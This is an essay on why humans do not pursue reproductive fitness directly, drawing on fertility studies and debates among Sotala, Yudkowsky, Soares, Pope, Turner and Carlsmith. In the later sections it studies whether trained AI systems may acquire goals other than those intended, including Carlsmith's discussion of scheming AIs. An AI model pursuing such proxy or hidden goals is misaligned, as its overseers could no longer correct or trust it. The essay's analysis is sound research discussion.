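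Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, reviewed evidence that wealthier and more successful people had fewer descendants. He called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of social behaviour in terms of natural selection, because sociobiologists assumed that people use favourable conditions to leave more descendants. Liu and Lummaa (2013) credit his challenge with drawing evolutionary biologists' attention to the subject. The pattern still appears in some countries going through the demographic transition. In a Chilean cohort described in *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, women had 2.7 children on average, and those of higher social position had fewer.

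Part of the fall in fertility occurred because parents no longer need as many births to be confident that some of their children will grow up. Suppose a couple want to be at least 95 per cent sure of having two surviving children. They need six births if each child has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, and only two if each has a 99 per cent chance. But this explanation applies only to people who want a family of a certain size. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would have more reason to keep having children as survival improved, since each birth would be more likely to produce an adult.

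In 1993, the anthropologist Daniel Pérusse defended this view by surveying men in Quebec and estimating how many conceptions their sex lives would have led to without contraception. Men of higher status did not have more children, but they would have had more conceptions, because they had more partners. So status still seemed to bring men the mating opportunities that would once have led to children.

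Pérusse did not use a random sample, and men may exaggerate about sex to researchers. Even if his result is right, it better supports the idea that people have separate drives than the idea that they pursue reproductive success. The men kept seeking status and sex after contraception had removed most of the reproductive benefit, and they seem not to have tried to restore it.

Vining's claim also has exceptions. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) found in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* that Swedes born into higher-status families had slightly more children than those from poorer ones. The difference was greater among men, because men from poor families were more likely to have none. So status could still help a man become a father, though it did not lead to the very large families of some rich Kipsigis men.

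### Do small families lead to more grandchildren?

Another defence is that parents with fewer children can give each one more education and money, and so may end up with more grandchildren. For this to work, children from small families must have many more children themselves than those from large families. If four siblings have an average of 1.8 children each, their parents have 7.2 grandchildren. A couple with two children would need each of them to have an average of 3.6 to match that.

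Kaplan and Lancaster describe a test of this idea by Kaplan and his colleagues, who asked men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, about their children and grandchildren. The men with the most grandchildren were those with the most children, more than twelve, but the most common number of children was two. Children from large families earned less, but they did not have fewer children. Kaplan and Lancaster add that richer men had no more children than poorer ones, although one would expect men maximising fitness to spend some of the extra money on a larger family.

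The researchers had recruited these men opportunistically, so the sample may not have been representative. Counting only grandchildren might also miss benefits of a small family that appear in later generations. Goodman and colleagues dealt with both problems by following 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to trace their descendants until the end of 2009.

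Coming from a small family did lead to more worldly success. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those of people from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. Many of these advantages persisted among their children and grandchildren, and the advantages were greatest in families that already had high status.

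But the small families did not end up with more descendants. Goodman and colleagues estimated the fitness of each person in the cohort by adding up

F = Σ r × v

where r is a living descendant's relatedness to that person, and v is the number of further children the descendant can expect to have. For example, a man whose four grandchildren expect one more child each, and whose two great-grandchildren expect 1.8 each, has an estimated fitness of 4 × ¼ × 1 + 2 × ⅛ × 1.8 = 1.45, if his own children are too old to have more.

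Estimated fitness rose in almost a straight line with the number of children and did not level off even in the largest families. If the defence were right, people with a moderate number of children would have had the highest fitness. The correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84, so researchers who can count only one generation probably still have a good measure of fitness.

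Couples who had many children may have been healthier or keener on family life, and may have passed this on. An average couple who had two more children might therefore gain fewer descendants than would be expected from the straight line. The cohort's descendants also lived in a peaceful country with a generous welfare state, whereas wealth might help a family survive a famine or a war. But if one line of descent had half as many children per person as another for four generations, it would end up with a sixteenth as many descendants. A disaster would have to be severe and very selective to make up for that.

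The trade-off defence is still popular. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, for example, describes parents in competitive societies as having fewer children to maximise those children's long-term reproductive success. The Swedish evidence suggests that having fewer children improves the children's careers rather than their reproductive success.

### Three explanations of low fertility

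If small families do not raise fitness, the main remaining explanations for them are mismatch, the rising cost of preparing a child for adult life, and the way people learn from one another how many children to have.

The simplest mismatch explanation is that births fell because contraception separated sex from having children. If so, births should fall when contraception becomes available, and people should not make up for the loss in some other way. The second prediction has held up well. But births in Europe began to fall many decades before the contraceptive pill, so modern contraception cannot have started the decline, although it made small families easier to have.

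Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) put more weight on parents' rising investment in each child. Wages came to depend more on schooling, and fewer children died before their parents' investment could pay off. According to Kaplan and Lancaster, American men with graduate degrees earned about 2.3 times as much as those with only elementary schooling in 1958, and more than 3.5 times as much in 1990. Parents who want their children to do well therefore have a reason to spend more on each child, and the same spending helps a child more when the parents have good schools and educated friends.

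This is also a kind of mismatch explanation, since Kaplan thinks people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these used to lead to more surviving descendants. But it makes more specific predictions, and several have held. It predicts that children from small families will be more successful, and that the benefit will be greatest where parents are best placed to use education, which is what Goodman and colleagues found. Similarly, in *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data*, the children of parents who limited their families grew taller on average.

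The explanation also predicts that people who spend longer in education will have fewer children. Kaplan and Lancaster report that among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those who had not finished high school had an average of 2.77 children, compared with 1.43 for those with graduate degrees. Nearly all of this difference arose because educated people married and started families later, and some ended up with fewer children than they wanted. However, Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder cite research suggesting that, at least in some places, having children hinders education more than the reverse.

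Cultural explanations start from the fact that people copy one another, and the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson argue that they tend to copy those with prestige. In modern societies, teachers, managers and other respected people often reach their positions by studying for longer and having children later. Others then copy their small families along with their clothes and manners, whether or not a small family will help them. If this is right, small families should spread from people with prestige to everyone else, even where they bring little economic benefit.

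The psychologist Lesley Newson and her colleagues propose a different mechanism, the kin-influence hypothesis. People in a traditional village talk mostly to relatives, who have an evolved interest in their having children and encourage them to, while people in a city talk mostly to friends and colleagues, who have no such interest. As the encouragement weakens, people gradually come to accept reasons for having fewer children. The hypothesis predicts that births should fall as people's social circles include fewer relatives, and that people who stay in close contact with their families should have more children.

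The evidence for these cultural predictions is mixed. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder think parents seem to imitate how prestigious people invest in their children. But in rural Aragón, shorter parents, who tended to be poorer, were more likely to stop having children early. That goes against the idea that small families spread downwards from the elite. It also fits poorly with Kaplan and Lancaster's account, in which richer families have the most to gain from limiting births. Women tend to have more children when they live near their husband's parents, as Newson would expect, but fewer when they live near their own. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder warn that the evidence on such family influences is largely anecdotal.

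These explanations may apply to different stages of the decline. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* distinguishes between what starts a fall in births, what spreads it and what keeps births low. Rising investment has the best evidence and could well have started the fall in many places. Imitation could then have spread small families to people who had less to gain from them. On either account, parents pursue status for themselves or their children and have fewer descendants as a result.

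### What this shows about inventive search

In most societies where wealthier people had larger families, people could pursue both wealth and children. A Kipsigis man who pursued cattle and prestige could marry more wives and have more children, so he would have behaved much the same whether or not he wanted descendants. His society already had a well-known way of turning wealth into children, so he did not have to invent one.

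The demographic transition separated the aim of socioeconomic success from the aim of having more descendants. A Swedish couple in the Uppsala cohort who had four children instead of two could have expected far more grandchildren, but somewhat lower marks and incomes for their children. Someone searching inventively for ways to have more descendants would have accepted that tradeoff and looked for ways to have still more children, but couples in the study averaged fewer than two.

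Behavioural ecologists could reply that people need time to learn how to behave in new conditions. A hunter finds out within a season whether a snowmobile is useful, whereas a couple may wait fifty years to see how many grandchildren they will have. Slow feedback would be a good explanation if people had been trying to have more descendants and choosing the wrong methods, but they were deliberately, and very successfully, having fewer children.

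Alexander mentions one modern technology that people use to have descendants, the sperm bank. He lists the wish to "reserve, at great cost, the opportunity to reproduce far into the future" among the desires that companies profit from. But men who pay to store sperm before medical treatment usually want to be able to have an ordinary family later, and most of them have no interest in donating it to anyone else.

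People are therefore flexible mainly in how they pursue the things they already want. They quickly take up guns, snowmobiles and university education, which sometimes raису their birth rates and sometimes lower them. If they had been as flexible in pursuing descendants, the richest societies in history would probably have had the largest families.

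## The view that selection had no goal to hand on

Natural selection is not a person and never set anyone a task, although writers often describe people who use contraception as failing at the one task it set them. If selection had no goal, it had none to pass on, and people who take no interest in their fitness have not failed to achieve one.

The writer Kaj Sotala argues for this view in an essay with two titles, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* and *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. He imagines breeding paler moths from a population of 100, in which a single gene has a light and a dark variant. He breeds all 36 moths that have two light copies, 36 of the 48 that have one of each, and 8 of the 16 that have two dark copies. If each of these contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the original 120 light copies become 5,400 and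 the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The light variant's fitness is therefore 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark variant's is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

These numbers measure how strongly Sotala favoured the light variant. He wanted pale moths, and it would be odd to say he was trying to make the moths fitter. If he had preferred dark ones, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness, because whichever variant a breeder selects is fitter by definition. The arithmetic is the same when birds select by eating the moths they can see.

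*Concepts of fitness and selection* makes the point more generally. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each. This is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. For example, they can say that pale moths leave more offspring because birds overlook them, instead of saying that pale moths are fitter.

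Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, distinguishes fitness as a description of how traits spread from fitness as a goal that explains how an organism's parts work together. The biologist Ernst Mayr needed only the description to explain why a warbler on his New Hampshire porch flew south on 25 August. He could say that its ancestors had inherited the same behaviour and reproduced successfully, without crediting the bird with a goal. Grafen defends the use of fitness as a goal, and holds that selection produces organisms that really are designed to pursue it. Woodford rejects this and argues that evolutionary biology cannot show that reproduction is an organism's ultimate aim.

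Even if Grafen is right, the goal belongs to the warbler's design, and the warbler itself need not want offspring. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) say that evolution optimises for a single objective, reproductive fitness. But they also say that reproduction is not a primary reinforcer, which is something animals find rewarding from birth, such as food or water. People who disagree about whether selection has an objective can therefore agree about what animals want.

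### Does the target keep moving?

Sotala also argues that selection has no single target because the traits it favours keep changing. In England, pale peppered moths were common until factory soot darkened their surroundings and made dark moths harder for birds to see. Pale moths became common again after the air became cleaner.

Some bacteria produce a poison together with its antidote. Once they have killed their rivals, the survivors are all immune, so making the poison wastes energy and selection begins to favour bacteria that do not make it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears, which gives poisoners an advantage again. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. Bushes that evolve trunks take light from their neighbours, but when every bush has become a tree, they all shade one another and produce less fruit than before.

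An AI researcher who posts as leogao replied that natural selection differs from breeding in the order of cause and effect. A breeder could choose a colour at random, and that colour would have higher fitness because he chose it. In nature, the surroundings change first, and the colour that helps moths survive and reproduce there spreads. This seems to be the better description, because it lets us predict which colour will spread when the soot clears.

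Another commenter pointed out that if animals move between cold and warm places, selection favours long fur in the cold places and short fur in the warm ones, but it favours "long fur if cold, short fur if warm" in both. Some animals do adjust like this. Sotala's figures for moths illustrate the benefit. In a polluted city, pale moths have three surviving offspring each and dark moths have four. Suppose the numbers are reversed in clean surroundings, and conditions alternate every generation. Over two generations, a moth of either fixed colour has 3 × 4 = 12 descendants, while one that could match its surroundings would have 4 × 4 = 16. The adaptable moth would still do better if changing colour reduced its offspring by up to 13 per cent each generation.

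A person who wanted descendants would be like the moth that matches its surroundings, because she could change her behaviour whenever doing so led to more surviving children. Her wish would have been more useful the more often the favoured traits changed, so the changes Sotala describes make it harder, if anything, to see why people lack it. The commenter's own explanation is that thinking about fitness would have demanded too much of our ancestors, and that explanation does not depend on whether selection has a goal.

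### Genes, children or a line of descent

Even if selection had a target, it would be hard to say exactly what it was, as Alex Turner, an AI-safety researcher, argued in a comment on Soares's essay. The history of selection fits equally well whether the target was copying genomes or copying any of the patterns of information that make up a person. Every child in the past had DNA, so nobody left more descendants by caring about the DNA as well as the child.

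Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) use a thought experiment to separate the two, in online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A new treatment replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, which makes the person immune to disease and leaves their personality unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that parents would eventually want this for their children almost everywhere. Whether those parents would be giving up what selection favoured depends on what we think that was:

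| What someone might want | Adopting a child | Donating sperm | The DNA treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies of their genes | No help | Helps | Destroys the copies |
| More children to raise | Helps | No help | Does no harm |
| A lasting line of descent | No help | Helps | Does no harm |

Selection did distinguish raising children from having them, because people have long raised stepchildren and orphans, and a man who raised only other men's children left no descendants of his own. But no past situation allowed selection to distinguish having descendants from passing on DNA.

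*Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that humans are only one of evolution's products, and that bacteria and trees arguably make up more of life. This complicates claims about what evolution as a whole tends to produce. It matters much less here, because human motives evolved through differences in reproduction among humans and their ancestors.

This uncertainty does not explain the gap, because people fall short of every goal in the table. Someone who wanted more copies of their genes or a lasting line of descent would have good reason to donate sperm or eggs. Someone who wanted more children to raise would look for ways to adopt and support dozens of them. Very few people do either.

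### Asking why without assuming a goal

We can ask why people lack a fitness goal without supposing that anything intended them to have one. Inherited motives spread when people who had them left more descendants than people who did not. The liking for sweet food spread this way, although selection had no goal of feeding anyone. If selection's lack of goals were enough to explain why people do not want descendants, people would not want food either. Something else must explain why one motive evolved and the other did not.

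The view removes one reason for surprise, since anyone who thinks of selection as a designer will expect people to share the designer's purpose. Without that assumption, we should expect people to have only motives that arose in their ancestors and were useful to them, or at least did little harm. But a wish for more children could have been one of those motives. It is as specific a trait as a sweet tooth, and Sotala's argument gives no reason why selection could not have favoured it.

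Sotala could reply that selection did favour it. He says that people still desire sex, having children and looking after them, but weigh these desires against other things, as he thinks they always have. Foragers had no modern contraception, but many practised infanticide. He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children and that 54 of 141 births recorded among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Farmers wanted larger families because their children could soon work. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that wealth is now returning people to the attitudes of foragers. If he is right, people with small families are still weighing their desires as their ancestors did.

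The figures are good evidence that people limited their families long before the pill, but weaker evidence that they gave up descendants to do so. Killing a newborn, like the long gaps between !Kung births, could have left a mother with more surviving children if she could not carry two. *The Anthropology of Childhood* also says that Ache parents put their own welfare above their children's, so this benefit cannot be the whole explanation. One of Sotala's critics added that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the dangers and physical strain of pregnancy.

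Sotala is right that people are not indifferent to having children. But he takes the strength of each desire as given. He does not explain why the desire for children has a stopping point while the desire for rank does not, or why people rarely look for easier ways to have more children. If foragers limited their families because children were hard to carry and feed, rich people with cars and nannies should want many more children.

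Most of the puzzle therefore remains. To solve it, researchers need to know which inherited motives arose in the past and how many surviving children each led to. They can investigate both without deciding whether selection has goals.

### From human evolution to trained AI systems

Sotala, Soares and Yudkowsky all wrote about human motives partly because of what they might imply about AI. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers that determine a system's behaviour so that it does better on the training tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Selection consistently favoured reproduction but produced people who want other things, such as sex and tasty food, whether or not these still lead to children. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful may come to want something that was only correlated with being helpful during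 training.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gives the example of Oreos and Doritos. The difference between what tasted good to our ancestors and what was good for them was small, but it grew large once people could manufacture food. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, he and Yudkowsky compare AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer who designs a machine from first principles.

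The argument does not require selection to have a goal. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* criticises the argument but accepts that one can restate it by comparing selection to a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The restated argument is that people do not want to minimise evolution's "loss", so AI systems may not want to minimise theirs.

One objection is that many people do want children, and Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. People compete for promotions and places at elite universities much more than for chances to donate sperm or eggs, and most tyrants did not use their power to have thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect new technology to widen the difference between what people want and what spreads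 their genes, as the DNA treatment would. If AI systems cared about kindness only as people care about genetic fitness, they might likewise find substitutes for kindness that humans would consider worthless.

The point about sperm donors is stronger than the point about DNA. Parents who chose the treatment would still have descendants, so they would miss the target only if it was copying DNA, and the past cannot establish that it was. A man who ignores sperm banks misses the target either way, because he forgoes both descendants and copies of his genes.

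Sotala accepts that a trained behaviour may no longer serve its original purpose when conditions change. But because most people still want children and care for them, he rejects the stronger claim that we should expect AI systems to depart unrecognisably from their trained behaviour. In leogao's view, the weaker claim is worrying enough, since old motives can lead to very new actions. People eradicated smallpox out of curiosity, altruism and fear of death, all of which existed long before anyone could eradicate a disease. Sotala answers that our ancestors would have understood that project and probably cheered.

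Other critics say that training differs too much from evolution for the comparison to be useful. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training to dog breeding, because developers choose both the training tasks and what to reward. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The essay concedes, though, that superintelligent dogs might replace humans with owners they liked better. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that selection could not act against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalise unwanted behaviour when they see it.

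Selection also acts on minds only indirectly. Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes cannot locate a learned idea, such as death, in a brain, and so cannot directly make people fear it. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network that contains the learned ideas. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that most of what each animal learned was lost when it died, while an AI system keeps what it learns from one training step to the next. He uses this difference to argue against a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities like the one that human culture made possible. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that a past case can still be useful evidence after someone has explained how it happened.

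Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that training acts on a mind much more directly than natural selection does, but they do not find this reassuring. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe. They think this is partly why selection sometimes produced people who really care about honesty, which was a simpler way to make them seem honest. Gradient descent can store far more detailed patterns of behaviour, so that simpler solution is less necessary.

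A commenter on Sotala's essay compares reward in AI training to fitness in the moth example. In one standard method, the change to the parameters after an action is

Δθ = α × G × ∇ ln π

where α is the learning rate, G is the reward that followed, and ∇ ln π is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Doubling the reward doubles the size of the change, but nothing in the formula makes the system want reward. The commenter cites an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right. The commenter calls this consistent behaviour, since the mouse did what training had reinforced. That is true, but anyone who had wanted a mouse that finds cheese would be disappointed.

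The human case shows that a process can favour an outcome for a very long time and still produce minds that do not pursue it for its own sake, even once they understand it. But we cannot infer from one species how often this happens, or how often it would happen if someone were watching for it and correcting it.

What else AI developers can learn from human evolution depends on why people lack a fitness goal. If genes could not specify one, the comparison with AI training is weak, because gradient descent can act on learned ideas directly. The comparison is stronger if people lack the goal because their other drives led to nearly as many children in the past. A system in training could likewise have motives that usually lead to the behaviour its developers want, and the developers would have no reason to correct it until it met a situation where those motives led to something else.

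## Whether inventive search for descendants would have paid in ancestral conditions

A forager who wanted as many surviving children as possible, and thought hard about how to have them, might have had far more than her neighbours or about the same number. If she had far more, it is hard to see why her motive did not spread. If she had about the same number, the drives were enough, which is reading (b) of the ancestral explanation. Reading (c), that selection could not readily have built such a motive, matters only if the motive would have led to more surviving children.

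Researchers rely on recent hunter-gatherers to learn about the foragers of 100,000 years ago. These groups are an imperfect guide, because many trade with farmers and live on land that farmers did not want.

### What an inventive forager could have found

A man's most obvious opportunity was to have children with more women. Brown, Laland and Borgerhoff Mulder (2009), in *Bateman's principles and human sex roles*, collected figures on reproductive success in 18 populations, including four groups of hunter-gatherers:

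| Group | Men: average | Men: variance | Women: average | Women: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aka (Central African Republic) | 6.3 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| !Kung (Botswana) | 5.1 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 4.3 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Ache (Paraguay) | 6.4 | 15.1 | 7.8 | 3.6 |

Some of the studies behind these figures counted births and others counted children who reached a certain age, so comparing men with women within a group is safer than comparing different groups.

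If everyone had the same prospects and children arrived at random, the variance in number of children would be about equal to the average number. The two are about equal among !Kung women, so luck could account for nearly all the differences between them. Among Hadza and Ache men, the variance is more than twice the average, so some of them must have had better prospects than others.

This is only a rough test. A woman cannot conceive again as soon as she has given birth, so luck alone should produce less variance than the rule predicts, and the test may miss real differences between women. The figures also describe people with ordinary motives, and someone with a new strategy might have done better than any of them.

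Still, something kept most men from having very large families. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (Ross, Hooper and colleagues, 2023) compared records of 80,223 people in 90 societies with data on 49 other species, and found that reproduction is spread more evenly among men than among males of most other mammals. Among foragers, only 14 per cent of married men have more than one wife.

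Ross and colleagues think the main reason is that human children need so much from both parents. A man can pass good genes to any number of children, but he has to divide his meat and time among them. Suppose a woman can raise three children with a husband's full help and two with half of it. A man with two wives then has four children instead of three. If each wife could raise only 1.5 children with half his help, the second wife would add nothing. Among the Pimbwe of Tanzania, men with more partners had fewer children. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because hunting is now illegal there and men struggle to provide for more than one family.

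Some forager men do gain reproductively from having several wives. *Polygyny without wealth* (Chaudhary, Salali and colleagues, 2015) found that polygynous men had higher reproductive fitness among the BaYaka of central Africa, who do not accumulate wealth. These men were not taller or stronger than others, but more people chose them in gift-giving games. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who farm as well as hunt, *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that prestigious men have more children within marriage, lose fewer of them and have more affairs. *Human athletic paleobiology* mentions similar links between men's status and their number of surviving children among the !Kung and the Ache.

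A forager who planned to father many children would therefore have had good reason to make himself popular, which most men want to do anyway. Even popularity might not have helped everywhere. According to *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men*, foraging skill and willingness to share did little to predict lifetime reproductive success among the Batek, hunter-gatherers in Malaysia.

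Women had less to gain from extra partners. In some South American societies, people believe that a child can have several fathers. Brown and colleagues report that children thought to have several fathers were more likely to survive, but their mothers did not have greater reproductive success overall.

Keeping children alive offered much larger gains. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* notes a suggestion that differences in child survival, rather than in births, mostly determined reproductive success throughout human evolution. Many children died young, so there was room to improve survival. *Human uniqueness?* reports that, on average, more babies die in their first year among hunter-gatherers than among chimpanzees. In the Finnish parishes described in *Testing the evolutionary basis of the predictive adaptive response hypothesis*, 42 per cent of people born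 between 1751 and 1877 died before age 15, similar to the figure for recent hunter-gatherers.

At that rate, a woman with five births raises 2.9 children. If she could reduce the death rate to 32 per cent, she would raise 3.4, or 17 per cent more. Typhoid and shigellosis, which spread through contaminated water, were among the main causes of death for Finnish children, and boiling the water would have saved some of these children. Their parents had fires and pots, and most of them presumably loved their children and would have tried anything to save them. But they did not know about bacteria, and wanting more descendants would not have given them that knowledge.

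The same goes for helping relatives and arranging good marriages. A woman who wanted her genes to spread would have fed her sister's children and married her daughter into a family with good hunters. But affection for her sister and concern for her daughter's comfort would have led her to do much the same.

The drives may have left more room for improvement in the timing of births. The !Kung woman in the earlier example had five births and raised three children. With gaps of three and a half years instead of four, she would have had 5.7 births and, at the same survival rate, raised 3.4 children, or 14 per cent more. She would have raised fewer than three only if survival had fallen from 60 per cent to below 52.5 per cent. Later researchers found no sign that !Kung women with more births lost a larger share of their children, so such a gain may well have been available. To get it, a mother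 would have had to wean a child who still wanted to nurse, which her love for the child would have made hard.

The Ache killed about a fifth of their children. Parents who wanted descendants would have tried to find someone to raise some of these children. If they had saved a tenth of them, they would have had about 2.5 per cent more surviving children, unless the extra children took food from their brothers and sisters.

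These are the best candidates for opportunities that people's drives did not lead them to take. They would have given some people a few per cent more descendants, or somewhat more than that, but nowhere near as many as a sperm bank makes possible.

### Why it is easier to improve a basket

For most of the past, people seem to have invented very little of any kind. Gabora and Kaufman (2010) say in *Evolutionary Approaches to Creativity* that the hand axe remained almost the only tool of choice for over a million years, and that its design barely changed. An inventive person may have had few good ideas or gained little from them.

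However, stone tools are poor evidence about marriage schemes. Human brains grew larger again between 600,000 and 150,000 years ago, and Gabora and Kaufman suggest that people may have used their larger brains to manipulate rivals, which leaves little for archaeologists to find.

Even when technology improved, individual inventors may not have been the ones who benefited. *Eureka!* points out that innovations often result from many people's small improvements over time. According to *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, most researchers think that faithful copying did more for human culture than individual intelligence did. *Not by transmission alone* argues that people need inventions before they can copy anything. A group does need inventions, but only a few of its members have to invent, and the rest can copy them and avoid failed experiments.

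The harm done by a failed experiment depends on what the experiment is for. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports a study in which people who had never made a basket planned and built one, and those who worked alone improved their designs in later attempts. A bad basket wastes some time and material, whereas a mother who tries a bad new way of feeding an infant may lose the infant.

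Suppose that one in ten new ideas for feeding children raises a child's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and the other nine lower it by 5. The average effect is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 points. Someone making baskets can try ten new ideas and keep the good one, but a mother has only a few children, so she would do better to feed them as her own mother did.

She would also struggle to recognise the good idea, just as she would struggle to tell which of two diets led to more births. Researchers would need to compare about 75 mothers who used the new method with 75 who did not, each with five children, to detect even a fall in child deaths from 42 to 32 per cent.

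By contrast, people can quickly tell from their hunger whether a new way of getting food has worked. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* proposes 15 kinds of result that human motives evolved to produce, such as eating nutritious food, getting recognition for one's status, and finding out where fruit trees are in blossom. People usually know within days whether they have achieved these results, so they can try again.

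A forager who wanted more descendants could have copied whoever had the largest family. This would have taught a !Kung woman little, because differences in family size between women were mostly due to chance. A man would have learned more, because the differences between men were less random, but usually only that he should hunt well and have friends.

People have nevertheless been inventive about family life. *Did Down-Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene-Culture Coevolution?* treats rules about how to choose a mate and who should raise children as human inventions, and says that such customs can spread within a few generations. Some of these customs probably led to more descendants. But a custom that helps families grow can spread because there are more children to learn it, or because neighbours admire it, even if nobody adopted it in order to have more descendants.

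Other people might also have been hostile to someone who set out to have more children. The Hadza share food widely and have no leaders among the women, and according to *Status does not predict stress*, they actively discourage anyone, man or woman, from seeking status. If they discourage a hunter from boasting, they would probably be harsher still on a man who said he meant to have more children than anyone else, since he would need to have them with other men's wives or daughters.

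Disapproval would have made the wish for descendants less useful, but it cannot explain why people lack that wish. The Hadza have to discourage status-seeking because people want status, so disapproval did not stop that desire from evolving. A man who wanted many children could also have avoided disapproval by keeping quiet about it.

### Whether genes could have built the wish

Turner's argument that genes cannot locate a learned idea in the brain is the best case for reading (c). In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, he accepts that genes can make people respond to a cute face, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in a predictable place. But every brain has to learn the idea of death, and where that idea ends up depends on experience. For example, people who are blind from birth use parts of the brain very differently from people who can see,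 so a circuit connected to the usual place for the idea of a person would miss it in them. Turner has at different times put the chance that genes can detect several such ideas at between 3 and 8 per cent.

Genes also have limited room for instructions. A comment on *the heritability of human values* compares roughly 25,000 human genes with about 100 trillion connections in the brain, or 4 billion per gene. The commenter thinks describing the inborn part of human desire might take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything an adult likes might take millions or billions. If so, adults must learn most of what they want.

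However, people do care about things that Turner says genes cannot detect. His examples include thinking about one's family and believing that someone has higher status. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that selection somehow gave people brains that reliably learn what high status is, and made many of them want it. A person may spend years earning the respect of internet forum members they have never met.

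Turner's critics suggest ways this could happen. One is that a crude inborn circuit picks out roughly the right thing early in life, and a learned idea then takes over. For example, a newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother but can be a person. Another is that genes work through signals from inside the body, such as hunger, which animals used to control their behaviour long before they evolved complicated brains.

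The desire for status might develop in a similar way. If genes make it pleasant to feel liked or admired, a child who sees thousands of smiles and frowns can learn what people in her village admire. She may then seek status in forms her ancestors never encountered, even though no gene encodes the idea of status.

A desire for descendants would be much harder to learn from its rewards than a desire for status, because births are few and the first comes only in adulthood. Grandchildren come later still. So the fact that people want status does not show that selection could as easily have made them want descendants.

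But selection could have produced something close to it more simply. People already had the idea of "my children" and strong feelings about them. The longing for a baby seems to fade after two or three children. Genes that made it fade more slowly would have given people a reason to have a fourth and a fifth, without having to locate any new idea in the brain.

Someone with that longing would want more babies to hold, and would think of inventive ways to get them if she had to, but she would still have no interest in donating eggs. Reading (c) is therefore a weak explanation of why people do not want larger families. It better explains why they do not want descendants they will never meet, and it best explains why they do not want to spread their genes, since our ancestors did not know genes existed.

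There is some evidence that people can care about descent itself. Sperm donors and their offspring use registries to look for each other, although they have never met. They may just be curious, or may have learned from their culture that blood relatives are important. But if people can care about a child because a database lists it as theirs, it's harder to believe that genes could never have made them want more such children.

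### Carlsmith's question

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines natural selection continuing for a very long time while human technology stays as it is now, as an analogy for how training might change an AI system's goals. People might come to value the spread of their genes for its own sake, or value something close to it, such as having as many children as possible. Or they might keep other long-term goals and have many children to gain power to achieve them.

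Carlsmith asks which of these would require the smallest change to existing human values, by which he means the change that selection could make most easily. He has no firm answer. He warns that selection acts on values only indirectly, through genes that build brains, and that culture complicates the question.

Selection could most easily have changed the strength of foragers' existing drives, because people already differ in these. Stronger sexual desire would have helped little, since couples were probably already conceiving about as soon as they could. The same is true of a longing for babies that faded more slowly. Such a longing makes a difference to people who can choose to stop at two children, but foragers had few reliable ways to make that choice.

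A wish for as many relatives as possible would have been risky. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* shows that genes that increase the folk version of inclusive fitness do not always spread. Someone who tried to increase it might have given too much help to others.

The small change that would have helped foragers most was probably an adjustment to an existing drive, such as a little more reluctance to abandon a newborn or a little less reluctance to wean a healthy three-year-old. Each such improvement would also have reduced the benefit of a fitness goal, because it would have provided some of the gains the goal was supposed to find. Carlsmith mentions that no animal seems to have evolved wheels, perhaps because selection has to build things in stages, and a fitness goal may have had a similar problem.

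### How long the wish would have taken to spread

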